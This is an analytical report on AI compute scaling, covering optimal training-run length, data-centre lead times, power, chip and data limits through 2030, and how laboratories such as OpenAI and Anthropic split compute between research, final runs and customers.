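The value of g is the sum of the natural logarithms of the yearly improvements in hardware and methods. In 2022, Sevilla and colleagues used 0.281 for hardware, which doubled in price-performance every 2.46 years, and 0.541 for methods, which had become 44 times as efficient over seven years. These add up to 0.822, so the best length, 1/g, is 1.22 years, or between 14 and 15 months. Epoch AI later updated the rates to 1.35-fold a year for hardware and threefold for methods. Their logarithms are 0.30 and 1.10, which raises g to 1.40 and shortens the best length to 8.6 months.

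The table shows what runs of other lengths would achieve, as a share of the best possible.

| Length of run | g = 0.822 | g = 1.40 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 45% | 67% |
| 6 months | 74% | 94% |
| 8.6 months | 89% | 100% |
| 12 months | 98% | 94% |
| 18 months | 98% | 70% |
| 24 months | 86% | 46% |

The curve is nearly flat around its peak. At the newer rates, a developer who trains for six months instead of 8.6 loses only 6%, and almost any other reason to hurry will outweigh that loss. Nine months is therefore better read as an upper limit on run length than as a forecast.

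Epoch AI's 90% interval for the limit on run length is 6.1 to 14.2 months. The interval is wide mostly because Epoch AI is unsure how fast methods improve, which it puts at two- to sixfold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists estimates of about threefold from two groups of researchers, one of them Epoch AI, and a guess of about fourfold from Dario Amodei. At fourfold, the limit would be about seven months. If runs keep lengthening at the recent rate, they will reach Epoch AI's limit in May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

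If GPT-6 Astra's training run took about four months, as its estimated compute suggests, and run length grows 1.4-fold a year from there, runs would reach 8.6 months in late 2028. That is later than Epoch AI's central date but within its interval.

Growing budgets strengthen the case for waiting, since a developer who starts later can spend more. With budgets included, g was 1.85 in the 2022 article and the best run length was 6.5 months. Epoch AI left budgets out of its update, reasoning that a developer can add newly bought chips to a run under way. But an addition to the article in May 2026 shows that budgets still matter in that case, because the developer may have to fix the training method at the start. With the 2022 rates, the best length was then 10.2 months, compared with 14–15 months when budgets don't grow. Putting the newer rates into the same formula, with spending growing 2.4-fold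 a year, gives about seven months.

The argument also assumes a fixed deadline, which most developers don't have. Sevilla and colleagues answered that laboratories start runs at different times, so the most compute-intensive model in any given quarter will come from the laboratory whose run was closest to the best length. The argument further assumes that developers buy their chips. If they can rent any number for any period, the formula no longer applies, and they do best to wait until just before the deadline and then run a huge number of chips briefly. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent, though on long contracts that make them more like owners. Breakdowns also favour shorter runs. Meta's logbook for OPT-175B records that its engineers couldn't keep 128 servers training for more than a day or two without a failure.

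*Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, a 2023 student project mentored by Epoch AI researchers, compared the theory with 95 past runs. The longest had taken six months, which ruled out the 5.4-month version of the limit but was consistent with the others. But developers did not seem to make the trade-off the theory describes. They trained on GPUs that were on average two and a half years old, which roughly halved the computing speed they got per dollar, and longer runs did not use worse hardware than shorter ones. Members of EleutherAI, an open research group, said they didn't plan around future chips because new generations arrive in large, unpredictable jumps. The project concluded with more than 95% confidence that the theory misdescribed how developers had chosen run lengths, but found its limits plausible.

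A researcher at Epoch AI largely accepted this in a later comment. He wrote that, in practice, developers weigh the improvement they see during training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late. He still expected training runs to be limited to about a year while chips and methods improve at recent rates. His reasoning seems right, since a developer who trains for much longer will be overtaken by one who started later with better chips and methods, even if neither has done the calculation.

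Training compute has been growing four- to fivefold a year. If training runs stop getting longer and nothing else changes, growth will slow to 2.9- to 3.6-fold a year. Developers can make up the difference by using more chips, either in larger clusters or in several clusters at once, but they have to get those chips sooner than they otherwise would.

### How long it takes to build

Lead time is the time between deciding to build computing capacity and being able to use it. Epoch AI's Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho (2025) argued that it grows with the size of the project, because larger investments need things that take longer to make:

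| What the developer has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Greatly expand an existing chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

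With a few days' notice, a cloud customer can reserve several hundred chips, enough for a run of around 10^24 FLOP. Larger buyers have to wait for deliveries. Meta waited about six months when it added 10,000 A100s to a cluster. The main delay in expanding a chip factory is the 12-to-18-month wait for machines from ASML, the Dutch company that supplies most of the equipment. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, took about three years to build its factory in Arizona, and permits can add years to such a project.

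From the top of the table to the bottom, investment increases tenfold four times and lead time grows by four to five years. This gives Edelman and Ho's rule that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to lead time.

Edelman and Ho think longer lead times will slow growth. Developers could prevent this by ordering early enough, but Edelman and Ho argue that investors won't pay for several tenfold increases at once. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip makers reacted with disbelief. Investors prefer to fund one increase, see what the resulting models earn, and then decide about the next. As lead times grow, they have to wait longer to see those earnings.

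Edelman and Ho estimated that OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025 and that the total was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, the total would reach $1 trillion in 5.3 years, around the end of 2030. They calculated that longer lead times would delay this to around 2035.

The five-year delay assumes that the waits accumulate. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is an increase of 1.8 factors of ten, so under the rule of one extra year per factor of ten, the lead time for the last cluster is 1.8 years longer than for the first. If that were the only delay, the trillion-dollar cluster would arrive in late 2032. It arrives in 2035 only if each year's growth has to wait for the growth before it. The added lead time then rises steadily from zero to 1.8 years over 5.3 steps, averaging 0.9 years a step and totaling 4.9 years.

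| Value of OpenAI's compute | On the 2.2-fold trend | With accumulated delays |
|---|---|---|
| $33 billion | Mid-2026 | Autumn 2026 |
| $73 billion | Mid-2027 | Early 2028 |
| $160 billion | Mid-2028 | Start of 2030 |
| $350 billion | Mid-2029 | Early 2032 |
| $1 trillion | Late 2030 | Late 2035 |

The result also depends on how much time the rule assigns to each tenfold increase. Edelman and Ho say a year at the start of their article, but later give eight months as their estimate and four as a plausible alternative. With accumulated delays, eight months puts the trillion-dollar cluster in early 2034, and four months puts it in mid-2032.

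Edelman and Ho expected growth in training compute to slow, but they acknowledge that lead times can be shorter than usual. They note that xAI built Colossus, its data centre for training Grok 3, in 122 days, when a site of that size would normally take up to two years. They also accept that a determined government could shorten lead times, and that developers can begin some steps, such as permits, before they have the money.

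Later sites have mostly been built faster than Edelman and Ho's table suggests. Epoch AI (2025) found that a gigawatt data centre can take two years or less to build. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) gives a range from just over a year to about 3.6 years for the sites in Epoch AI's database. These times understate the full lead time because Epoch AI counts from when satellite images or permits show that work on the site has begun, by which time the developer has already found land and arranged a power supply. Edelman and Ho used Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana as an example of a slow project, with a lead time of four to five years and completion in late 2029 or 2030. Epoch AI now expects it to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028.

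Spending in 2026 has also grown faster than Edelman and Ho expected. They took their 2.2-fold rate from OpenAI's yearly spending on compute, which had risen from about $6 billion to $13 billion. At that rate, OpenAI would have spent $35 billion in 2026, well below the $50 billion it planned. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent over $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter, 84% more than a year before, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Between January and October, the four companies raised their spending plans for the year from about $640 billion to $720–740 billion. In April, when the expected total was nearly $700 billion, Axios judged even this too little to meet demand (*AI's compute wars*, 2026).

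One year is a weak test of the forecast, which implied only about two months of accumulated delay by mid-2026. The large companies' contracts are stronger evidence against it. At the end of September, Google had $924 billion of future purchase commitments and another $152 billion of leases and other obligations that had not yet begun. A company with commitments this large is ordering each tenfold increase before it sees what the last one earns. Anthropic has commitments running to 2045, and several developers are building its data centres at the same time. When projects overlap like this, the delay should be closer to the one-off 1.8 years than to five years, provided lenders keep financing orders so far ahead of revenue.

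There are some signs of strain. Fitzgerald reported that Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity. The largest planned data centres also imply slower growth than in the past two years. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing power in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, faster than the nine-month doubling time that *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) measured over a longer period.

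| Date | Largest data centre | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 (xAI) | 100,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 300,000 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 690,000 |
| July 2026 (projected) | Colossus 2 (xAI) | 1.1 million |
| October 2027 (projected) | Goodnight (Google) | 2.0 million |
| January 2028 (projected) | Hyperion (Meta) | 3.7 million |

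Growth from 1.1 million to 3.7 million in 18 months means doubling every ten months. At the earlier pace, the record would be about 6.5 million in January 2028. Companies may close part of the gap by announcing more sites or enlarging planned ones.

Much larger runs are possible even at the slower pace. At 40% utilisation, Hyperion's chips could perform about 3.3 × 10^28 FLOP in 8.6 months, or 35 times the estimate for Astra. If training compute grew fivefold a year from Astra, it would reach that level in late 2028. A run that started at Hyperion in January 2028 would finish slightly earlier, though Meta would have to use the whole site for it.

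### When the leading developers run out of chips to take

The leading developers have so far been able to increase their compute faster than world chip production has grown because they use a minority of the chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five of them had at the end of 2025. The shares below assume that operators were then running 16 million H100-equivalents, Epoch AI's figure if chips take about three months to install.

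| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% interval | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

The remaining 62% or so serves smaller language-model companies, openly available models, image and video generation, and systems such as those that choose advertisements and posts on social media. If installation takes six months instead of three, only about 12 million were running, and the five developers' share was about half.

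Josh You of Epoch AI gives an example of how quickly this headroom could disappear. If OpenAI and Anthropic together use 20% of the world's AI compute, and their compute grows fourfold a year while the world total grows threefold, their share is multiplied by 4/3 each year. It doubles in ln 2 ÷ ln(4/3), or 2.4 years, and reaches 80% in 4.8 years.

Threefold growth for the world now looks slightly too high. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. If sales keep growing at that rate, the total stock will eventually grow at the same rate. Total capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to November, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. The table repeats You's example with the lower rate.

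| Years from start | Share if the world total grows 3-fold | Share if it grows 2.5-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 27% | 32% |
| 2 | 36% | 51% |
| 3 | 47% | 82% |
| 4 | 63% | — |
| 5 | 84% | — |

With this one change, the two companies would be using most of the world's AI compute in three years instead of five. If Google, Meta and xAI grew as fast, the five developers would reach the limit even sooner. Together they used 38% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If their use grew fourfold a year, they would be using all of it by the end of 2027 if the world total grew 2.5-fold a year, or by early 2029 if it grew threefold. No group of developers will reach 100%, because other users will pay to keep their chips. The 30% rise in rental prices in early 2026 may be an early sign of this competition.

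The leading developers may slow down before then. OpenAI expected its data centres' power capacity to reach the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, its power capacity will have grown about 2.5-fold a year from the end of 2025, down from threefold a year until then. More efficient chips would raise the growth in its computing power to perhaps 3.3-fold a year. With the world's total computing power growing 2.5-fold a year, OpenAI's share would take two and a half years to double.

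Chip sales could also speed up. Epoch AI saw signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they were not statistically significant and may only reflect the gap before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. The total computing power of Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to about 2 million H100-equivalents.

Once the headroom is gone, fourfold annual growth would require the industry's capital expenditure to more than double every year from about $1 trillion. The exact multiple depends on how fast the amount of new compute per dollar rises. In 2025, the large cloud companies raised their capital expenditure by about 70% and newly installed compute grew 2.7-fold, so each dollar bought about 1.6 times as much new compute as the year before. If that rate of improvement continued, spending would need to rise 2.5-fold a year. At the more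 usual rate of 30% a year, it would need to triple.

Companies' plans fall well short of this. Fitzgerald thinks Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft will probably spend a combined $1 trillion in 2027. This is about 37% more than in 2026, and enough for new compute to grow 1.8- to 2.2-fold.

Suppliers further up the chain would also have to expand. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* notes that if companies spend $2 trillion a year on AI infrastructure, suppliers have to produce $2 trillion worth of components, including copper wire, turbines and transformers. At normal profit margins, factories for these components are worth building only if demand from AI lasts for 10 to 30 years. A turbine maker who expects the boom to end would therefore be unwise to build a plant for it, even though a chip buyer who expects to recover the money in five years can reasonably order more.

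You stresses that slower spending would not stop compute from growing. Suppose the stock of compute has been growing 2.5-fold a year, spending then stays flat, and chips improve by 30% a year. If nobody retires old chips, the stock would still grow about 1.8-fold in the first year, 1.6-fold in the second and 1.5-fold in the third.

### What power, chips and data would allow by 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that would be technically possible by 2030, leaving aside whether anyone would pay for it. Its answer was about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, or 10,000 times GPT-4. It considered each possible limit separately:

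| Limit | Expected supply by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across several campuses | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips for one run | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Data links between campuses | 4–20 petabits a second | 3 × 10^29 to 2 × 10^31 |
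| Delays inside the run | — | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Epoch AI expected power to be the first limit developers would meet. Training Llama 3.1 405B needed about 27 megawatts, and a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would use 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI assumed that by 2030 chips would be four times as energy-efficient, that 8-bit numbers would double the efficiency again, and that runs would last three times as long, or about seven months. Together, these changes would reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama, or about 6 gigawatts.

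To estimate how much power one developer could get, Epoch AI started from about 40 gigawatts of American data-centre capacity in 2024. Growth of 15% a year would bring this to about 90 gigawatts by 2030. Other uses would take 60 gigawatts, leaving 30 for AI. If the largest company had a third of that and put 80% of its share into one training run, that run could use about 8 gigawatts.

The buildout has gone much faster than that. American AI data centres are on course to use 20–30 gigawatts by late 2027, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, so they may reach the level Epoch AI had expected for 2030 more than two years early. At the same proportions, one developer would then have 5–8 gigawatts, although chips in 2027 will do less computation per gigawatt than those in 2030. The record for power capacity at a single data centre has doubled every ten months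 since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. New Carlisle had about 1.1 gigawatts in the spring of 2026, and if the trend continued, one campus would pass 6 gigawatts in 2028. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projected that the largest system in 2030 would need 9 gigawatts, according to Epoch AI's newsletter.

Developers have kept up this pace partly by generating their own electricity. In the United States, building a new transmission line takes about ten years, connecting a new power plant to the grid takes about five, and transformers can take two years to arrive. But a company can build a gas or solar plant in under two years. The Stargate site in Texas is starting with its own gas generators and will connect to the grid later. This costs more, but electricity is still a smaller expense than the chips. Epoch AI estimated that power would cost about 40% as much as the chips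 in 2030, even if developers had to pay for all the new power plants. It thought the approach would become much harder above about 100 gigawatts.

Chip supply has also exceeded the 2024 estimates. Epoch AI calculated that a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents. If one developer could get 20% of the world's supply, the world would need about 100 million. By the end of 2025, 20 million had been sold. If that total grew 2.6-fold a year, it would pass 100 million in the autumn of 2027.

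In 2024, the supply of AI chips was limited less by TSMC's capacity to make processors than by packaging, which joins the processor to its memory, and by production of the fast memory itself. Nvidia's H100s needed only about 5% of one of TSMC's advanced production lines that year. TSMC roughly doubled its packaging capacity during 2024 and planned to add 60% a year through 2026. Memory makers had sold nearly all their output until 2026, and SemiAnalysis found that expensive memory was still delaying new servers in 2026. If these constraints eased, AI companies would next have to outbid Apple and other customers for TSMC's most advanced lines, as Apple outbid others for about 90% of one line in 2023.

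Data is the most uncertain limit. The largest known training sets in 2024 had about 15 trillion tokens, and Epoch AI estimated that the public web held about 500 trillion after removing duplicates. Developers get the best results when they increase data and parameters in roughly equal proportion, so using 30 times as much data would mean training a model 30 times as large, with 900 times as much compute. Web text alone would therefore support runs of up to about 8 × 10^28 FLOP, slightly less than half the 2030 figure. Images, audio and video could perhaps triple the supply. The estimate excludes text that AI models write for training, which could add much more if it is good enough. It also excludes the growing use of reinforcement learning, which gets its training signal from attempts at tasks.

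Moving data between chips seems less restrictive. After each batch of tokens, all the chips have to exchange data so that they make the same adjustment to the parameters before starting the next batch. A signal takes about 55 milliseconds to travel around an 11,000-kilometre loop of fibre linking America's main data centres, and each adjustment needs two trips. A 300-day run could therefore make about 240 million adjustments. Epoch AI calculated that, with 60 million tokens in each batch, this would allow a run of about 6 × 10^31 FLOP, 300 times the 2030 figure.

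The amount of data in each exchange is a tighter limit than the distance. For a model with 16 trillion parameters, sending the corrections through a single modern network switch takes about five seconds, which would limit a 300-day run to 3 × 10^28 FLOP. Developers can use many switches in parallel, and Epoch AI considered 8 to 32 between each pair of sites realistic. Using that many, with faster switches by 2030, would raise the limit to at least 3 × 10^29 FLOP. The extra fibre would cost little compared with the chips. Google had already trained Gemini Ultra across several data centres by 2023.

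Developers may need to do the same for a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP. At 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision, finishing it in 8.6 months takes about 22 million H100-equivalents, six times as many as Hyperion should have in January 2028. If the largest site keeps doubling every ten months after that, one campus would be big enough in early 2030. With 8-bit numbers, the run would need half as many chips, and a large enough campus could be ready about ten months earlier.

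If the estimate for Astra is right, training compute is roughly on course to reach this level on time. Starting from 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP in September 2026, it would reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP in January 2030 if it grew fivefold a year, or that summer if it grew fourfold. At threefold growth, which is about what the recent trend would slow to once runs stop getting longer, it would take until the summer of 2031.

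## How a laboratory divides its compute between research, final runs and users

OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024 and was on course to spend about $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Even so, GPT-5's final run in 2025 was smaller than GPT-4.5's. More compute in total makes a larger run possible, but the laboratory also has experiments to run, other models to train and customers to serve. The size of the largest run depends on how much it gives to each:

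largest run = total compute × R&D share × final runs' share of R&D × largest run's share of final runs

A laboratory divides its compute between serving users and R&D, which here covers everything else, including research and final training runs. It can change these shares without buying more chips, so its largest run can grow faster than its total compute for a while, or shrink while the total grows.

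### OpenAI's compute in 2024

The best-known estimate of the split is Epoch AI's for OpenAI in 2024. It starts from press reports about documents that OpenAI showed to investors, which put spending at $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research. OpenAI had spread the research cost over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed this meant two years and so estimated that OpenAI spent $2 billion on research. Outsiders don't know how OpenAI separates training from research, so Epoch AI combined them into $5 billion of R&D compute.

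Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final runs for models that OpenAI released or announced from about April 2024 to March 2025. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI trained at Microsoft's cluster in Goodyear, was by far the most expensive. Epoch AI estimated that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, and the geometric midpoints of its ranges for chips, training time and price give a cost of about $390 million. All the final runs together, including those for GPT-4o and the video model Sora Turbo, cost about $480 million, or 9.6% of R&D compute spending.

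| Use of compute, OpenAI, 2024 | Spending | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5's final run | about $0.4 billion | 6% |
| Final runs of other released models | about $0.1 billion | 1% |
| Experiments and other R&D | about $4.5 billion | 66% |
| Serving users | $1.8 billion | 26% |

The main result, that most R&D compute didn't go to final runs, doesn't depend much on the assumptions. The final runs' share would be 8% if OpenAI had spread its research costs over three years, and 12% if it hadn't spread them at all. Even with all three inputs for GPT-4.5 at the top of their ranges, its run would have cost $1.2 billion, less than a quarter of R&D spending.

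The share for serving users is less certain. The investor documents date from September 2024, so their figures for the last months of the year are projections. They also presumably leave out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products, such as Copilot, so the total compute used to run those models was higher than the table shows.

### What company filings have added

Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to disclose their R&D compute spending. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the costs of the two companies' final runs and compared them with OpenAI's.

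| Company | Period | R&D compute | Final runs' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo family, the share falls to about 12%. That is a lower bound, because the R&D total still includes whatever MiniMax spent on experiments for Hailuo.

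Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend proportionally more on final runs, because they can skip many experiments by learning from the leaders which ideas work. MiniMax, which Anthropic has accused of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models, fits this expectation. Z.ai is also behind the frontier, but its share of spending on final runs is close to OpenAI's. Three companies are too few to settle the question, but if exploration takes most of the money, a follower could reproduce a frontier model for a fraction of what it cost to develop.

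These are shares of spending. Chips stand idle more often during experiments than during final runs, while researchers fix errors or wait between jobs, so a dollar spent on experiments produces fewer operations. If final runs reached 40% utilisation and everything else in R&D reached 20%, OpenAI's final runs would account for 17.5% of its R&D operations but only 9.6% of its R&D spending.

The split between R&D and serving users varies more between companies. The next table combines the estimate for OpenAI with Epoch AI's breakdown of three other developers.

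| Company | Period | R&D compute | Serving users | R&D share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax | January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai | January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

Z.ai had only $27 million of revenue in those six months, so it needed little compute for customers. According to Epoch AI, R&D's share of OpenAI's compute fell to roughly half in 2025 as the company's products grew. The figures for Anthropic come from press reports of its projections, and Epoch AI calls them somewhat speculative.

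Anthropic's stock market filing has since provided better figures. The company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Most of this went to R&D, and less than a third is estimated to have gone to serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). The share used to serve customers therefore seems to have fallen from about 40% in 2025, even though revenue was 14 times that of the first half of 2025.

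The likely reason is that Anthropic earned much more from each dollar of compute it used to serve customers. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the half-year. Anthropic therefore spent at most about 18 cents on compute for customers per dollar of revenue, compared with 60 cents in 2025. Some of the difference may be due to accounting, because the 2025 figure assumes that compute was the whole cost of serving customers.

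A final run at 10^26 FLOP, the ceiling Anthropic gave for most of its models, costs about $200 million. That is less than 5% of what the filing shows the company spent on R&D compute in the half-year.

### What the rest of R&D compute does

Much of it goes to test runs, which start with small models and move on to larger ones to check that the best designs still win. The last of these, which people in the industry call derisking runs, prepare directly for the final run. Other jobs crash, or turn out after several days to contain a mistake. Companies also train whole models that they never release. Total R&D compute can therefore be ten times that of the final runs, well above the multiple of 1.2 to 4 that Cottier and colleagues assumed for developing a single model. (Some of the R&D total is also for models that come out in later years.)

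Reinforcement learning uses more chip-hours per operation than pretraining. The model has to write out each attempt at a task, one token at a time, before the training program can score it, and chips do this less efficiently. At 10% utilisation instead of 25%, the same number of operations needs 2.5 times as many chip-hours. The stage was still fairly small in 2024. For o1 and OpenAI's other early reasoning models, Epoch AI assumed that the extra training took between 1% and 30% as much compute as the underlying model. The reinforcement learning that produces a released model counts as part of its final run, while trials of new tasks and scoring methods count as experiments.

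Laboratories also use finished models to write training material, such as worked solutions to mathematics problems. Generating this synthetic data takes the same kind of computing as answering a customer, but its cost counts as R&D. The cost of running researchers' coding agents presumably does too. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was doubling roughly every month. At that pace it would grow 64-fold in half a year. The customer price probably overstates what the computing costs OpenAI, but use growing this fast must soon either slow down or take chips from other work.

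### When customers want the same chips

Anthropic's revenue rose about 2.5-fold, from $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $11.6 billion in the second. Its spending on compute rose only 1.7-fold, from $3.3 billion to $5.6 billion. The $5.6 billion figure comes from a filing cited in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). Axios reported that paying customers ran into usage limits and outages that spring. Anthropic capped usage during peak hours, and OpenAI responded by saying it would double its own limits.

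Anthropic could not have planned for such demand. Amodei thought the company could grow 80-fold in 2026, according to a New York Times report that Parekh quoted in *AI*. He had also said that the company would go bankrupt if it bought too much compute and the demand failed to appear, and that there was "no hedge on earth" against this. He signalled that he would rather lose some customers for a while than take that risk.

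Anthropic could have relieved the shortage by moving chips from research to customers, but the cut to research could have been large. If customers use 30% of a laboratory's compute and their demand doubles before any new chips arrive, the laboratory can meet it in full only by cutting R&D from 70% of the total to 40%, a loss of over two-fifths of its research compute. Anthropic evidently did not go that far, since R&D still took most of its compute in the first half of the year. Its reasons may have been partly commercial. Many customers pay a flat subscription, so more usage at peak hours brings in little extra money, while a better model can attract many new customers.

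A laboratory can share some chips between training and users without sacrificing either, because demand from users varies during the day and training jobs can wait until the evening. A source told Axios that Anthropic schedules training around peak hours to reduce costs. The company has also built software that assigns work to different kinds of chip across several clouds, which took "years of significant investment", according to the filing. But using chips for research at night doesn't add capacity for customers at peak hours.

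Demand for AI seems to be outgrowing supply across the industry, not just at one company. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) summarised an analysis in which the number of tokens that the world's chips could serve was growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand seemed to be growing about tenfold. Better chips and software narrow the gap somewhat. Another Epoch AI estimate, in *Data Insights*, found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, but that is still less than half the estimated growth in demand. Until prices or usage limits close the gap, any chip used for a final run or an experiment could instead serve paying users.

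### How long a final run can outgrow the total

When a laboratory's largest run grows faster than its total compute, the run's share of the total rises by the ratio of the two growth rates each year. The time it takes to reach a given share is:

years = ln(final share ÷ starting share) ÷ ln(growth of run ÷ growth of total)

Suppose a laboratory's final training run starts at 5% of its compute for the year, close to GPT-4.5's 6%, and the compute for that run grows fivefold a year. If the laboratory's total compute grows 2.2-fold a year, the run's share reaches 11% after one year, 26% after two and 59% after three, passing half after 2.8 years. If the total grows fourfold a year, the share rises by a quarter each year and takes 10.3 years to reach half.

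Edelman and Ho, whose work for Epoch AI on lead times is the source of the 2.2-fold rate, gave a shorter estimate. They wrote in 2025 that laboratories might keep training compute growing fivefold a year for another one or two years by giving training a larger share of their compute. They gave no starting share or upper limit. If the share starts at 5%, their range implies that laboratories would stop raising it somewhere between 11% and 26%.

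For a single training run, a ceiling of about a quarter of a company's annual compute seems more realistic than half. OpenAI used roughly half of its compute for R&D in 2025, so a run that took half of the total would have left nothing for experiments or other models. Even a four-month run on all of a company's chips would use only a third of its compute for the year, assuming the number of chips stayed constant.

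However, the 2.2-fold figure is the growth in OpenAI's spending. If each dollar buys 30% more computing every year, compute grows about 2.9-fold, and laboratories could sustain fivefold growth for longer. The table shows how long it could last in each case.

| Growth of total compute per year | From 5% to a quarter | From 5% to half | From 2% to half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2-fold | 2.0 years | 2.8 years | 3.9 years |
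| 2.9-fold | 2.9 years | 4.1 years | 5.8 years |
| 4-fold | 7.2 years | 10.3 years | 14.4 years |

The last column matters because OpenAI's largest run seems to have fallen from about 6% of its compute spending in 2024 to about 2% in 2026, with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2025, much faster than Edelman and Ho assumed, so it could train a bigger model without taking compute from research. On these figures, the reprieve that Edelman and Ho expected to end by 2027 has hardly begun. But the estimate for Astra could be off by a factor of ten. If OpenAI used ten times as much compute, the run took about 20% of the year's total, and OpenAI has little room left to raise that share.

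A laboratory's total compute also can't keep growing fourfold a year for ten years, because by Epoch AI's figures OpenAI and Anthropic would be using most of the world's AI compute within three to five years. If the total grows fourfold a year for three years and 2.2-fold a year after that, a training run that starts at 5% of the total reaches a quarter of it after about four years and half after five.

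Shifting compute to the largest run works only once. Raising that run's share of the laboratory's compute from 5% to half makes it ten times larger, equivalent to about 17 months of growth at fivefold per year. After that, the run can grow only as fast as the laboratory's total compute.

### Choosing a large run's design from small ones

Giving the final run a larger share of compute leaves less for customers or experiments, and experiments directly affect how good the final run is. A laboratory has enough compute to do its largest run only once, so it has to choose the design beforehand by extrapolating from the loss curves of runs that use much less compute. Researchers train each candidate at several sizes because the best design for a small model is not always the best for a large one.

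Suppose a laboratory is choosing between two designs for a run of 10^26 FLOP. Design A has a loss of 3.00 at 10^20 FLOP, and its loss falls as compute^(−0.050). Design B starts slightly worse, at 3.06, but its loss falls as compute^(−0.054). (The numbers are invented, and lower loss is better.)

| Compute of run (FLOP) | Loss of design A | Loss of design B |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 3.000 | 3.060 |
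| 10^21 | 2.674 | 2.702 |
| 10^22 | 2.383 | 2.386 |
| 10^23 | 2.124 | 2.107 |
| 10^26 | 1.504 | 1.451 |

A laboratory that tested only the first size would choose A. One that tested up to 10^22 FLOP would see the gap closing and might guess that the curves were about to cross. The run at 10^23 FLOP, a thousandth of the final run's size, confirms that they do. Design A would need about twice the final run's compute, or another 10^26 FLOP, to match B's final loss. The eight small runs together use only 0.2% of the final run's compute.

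Real laboratories compare far more than two designs. They must choose the mixture of training data, the model's number of parameters, many details of its structure and how large an adjustment to make after each batch, and some of these choices affect one another. Testing 500 designs at the four small sizes would take more than half the compute of the final run. Researchers therefore drop most designs after the smallest tests, and sometimes discard one that would have performed best at full size.

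Scaling curves also miss some problems. Training can become unstable in a large model even when every smaller version behaved well, and a lower loss doesn't guarantee that the model will respond well to reinforcement learning. Laboratories therefore do derisking runs at a substantial fraction of full size. Edelman and Ho also say that one reason to grow in steps is to learn how a method scales before committing to a much larger run or to the data centres for it.

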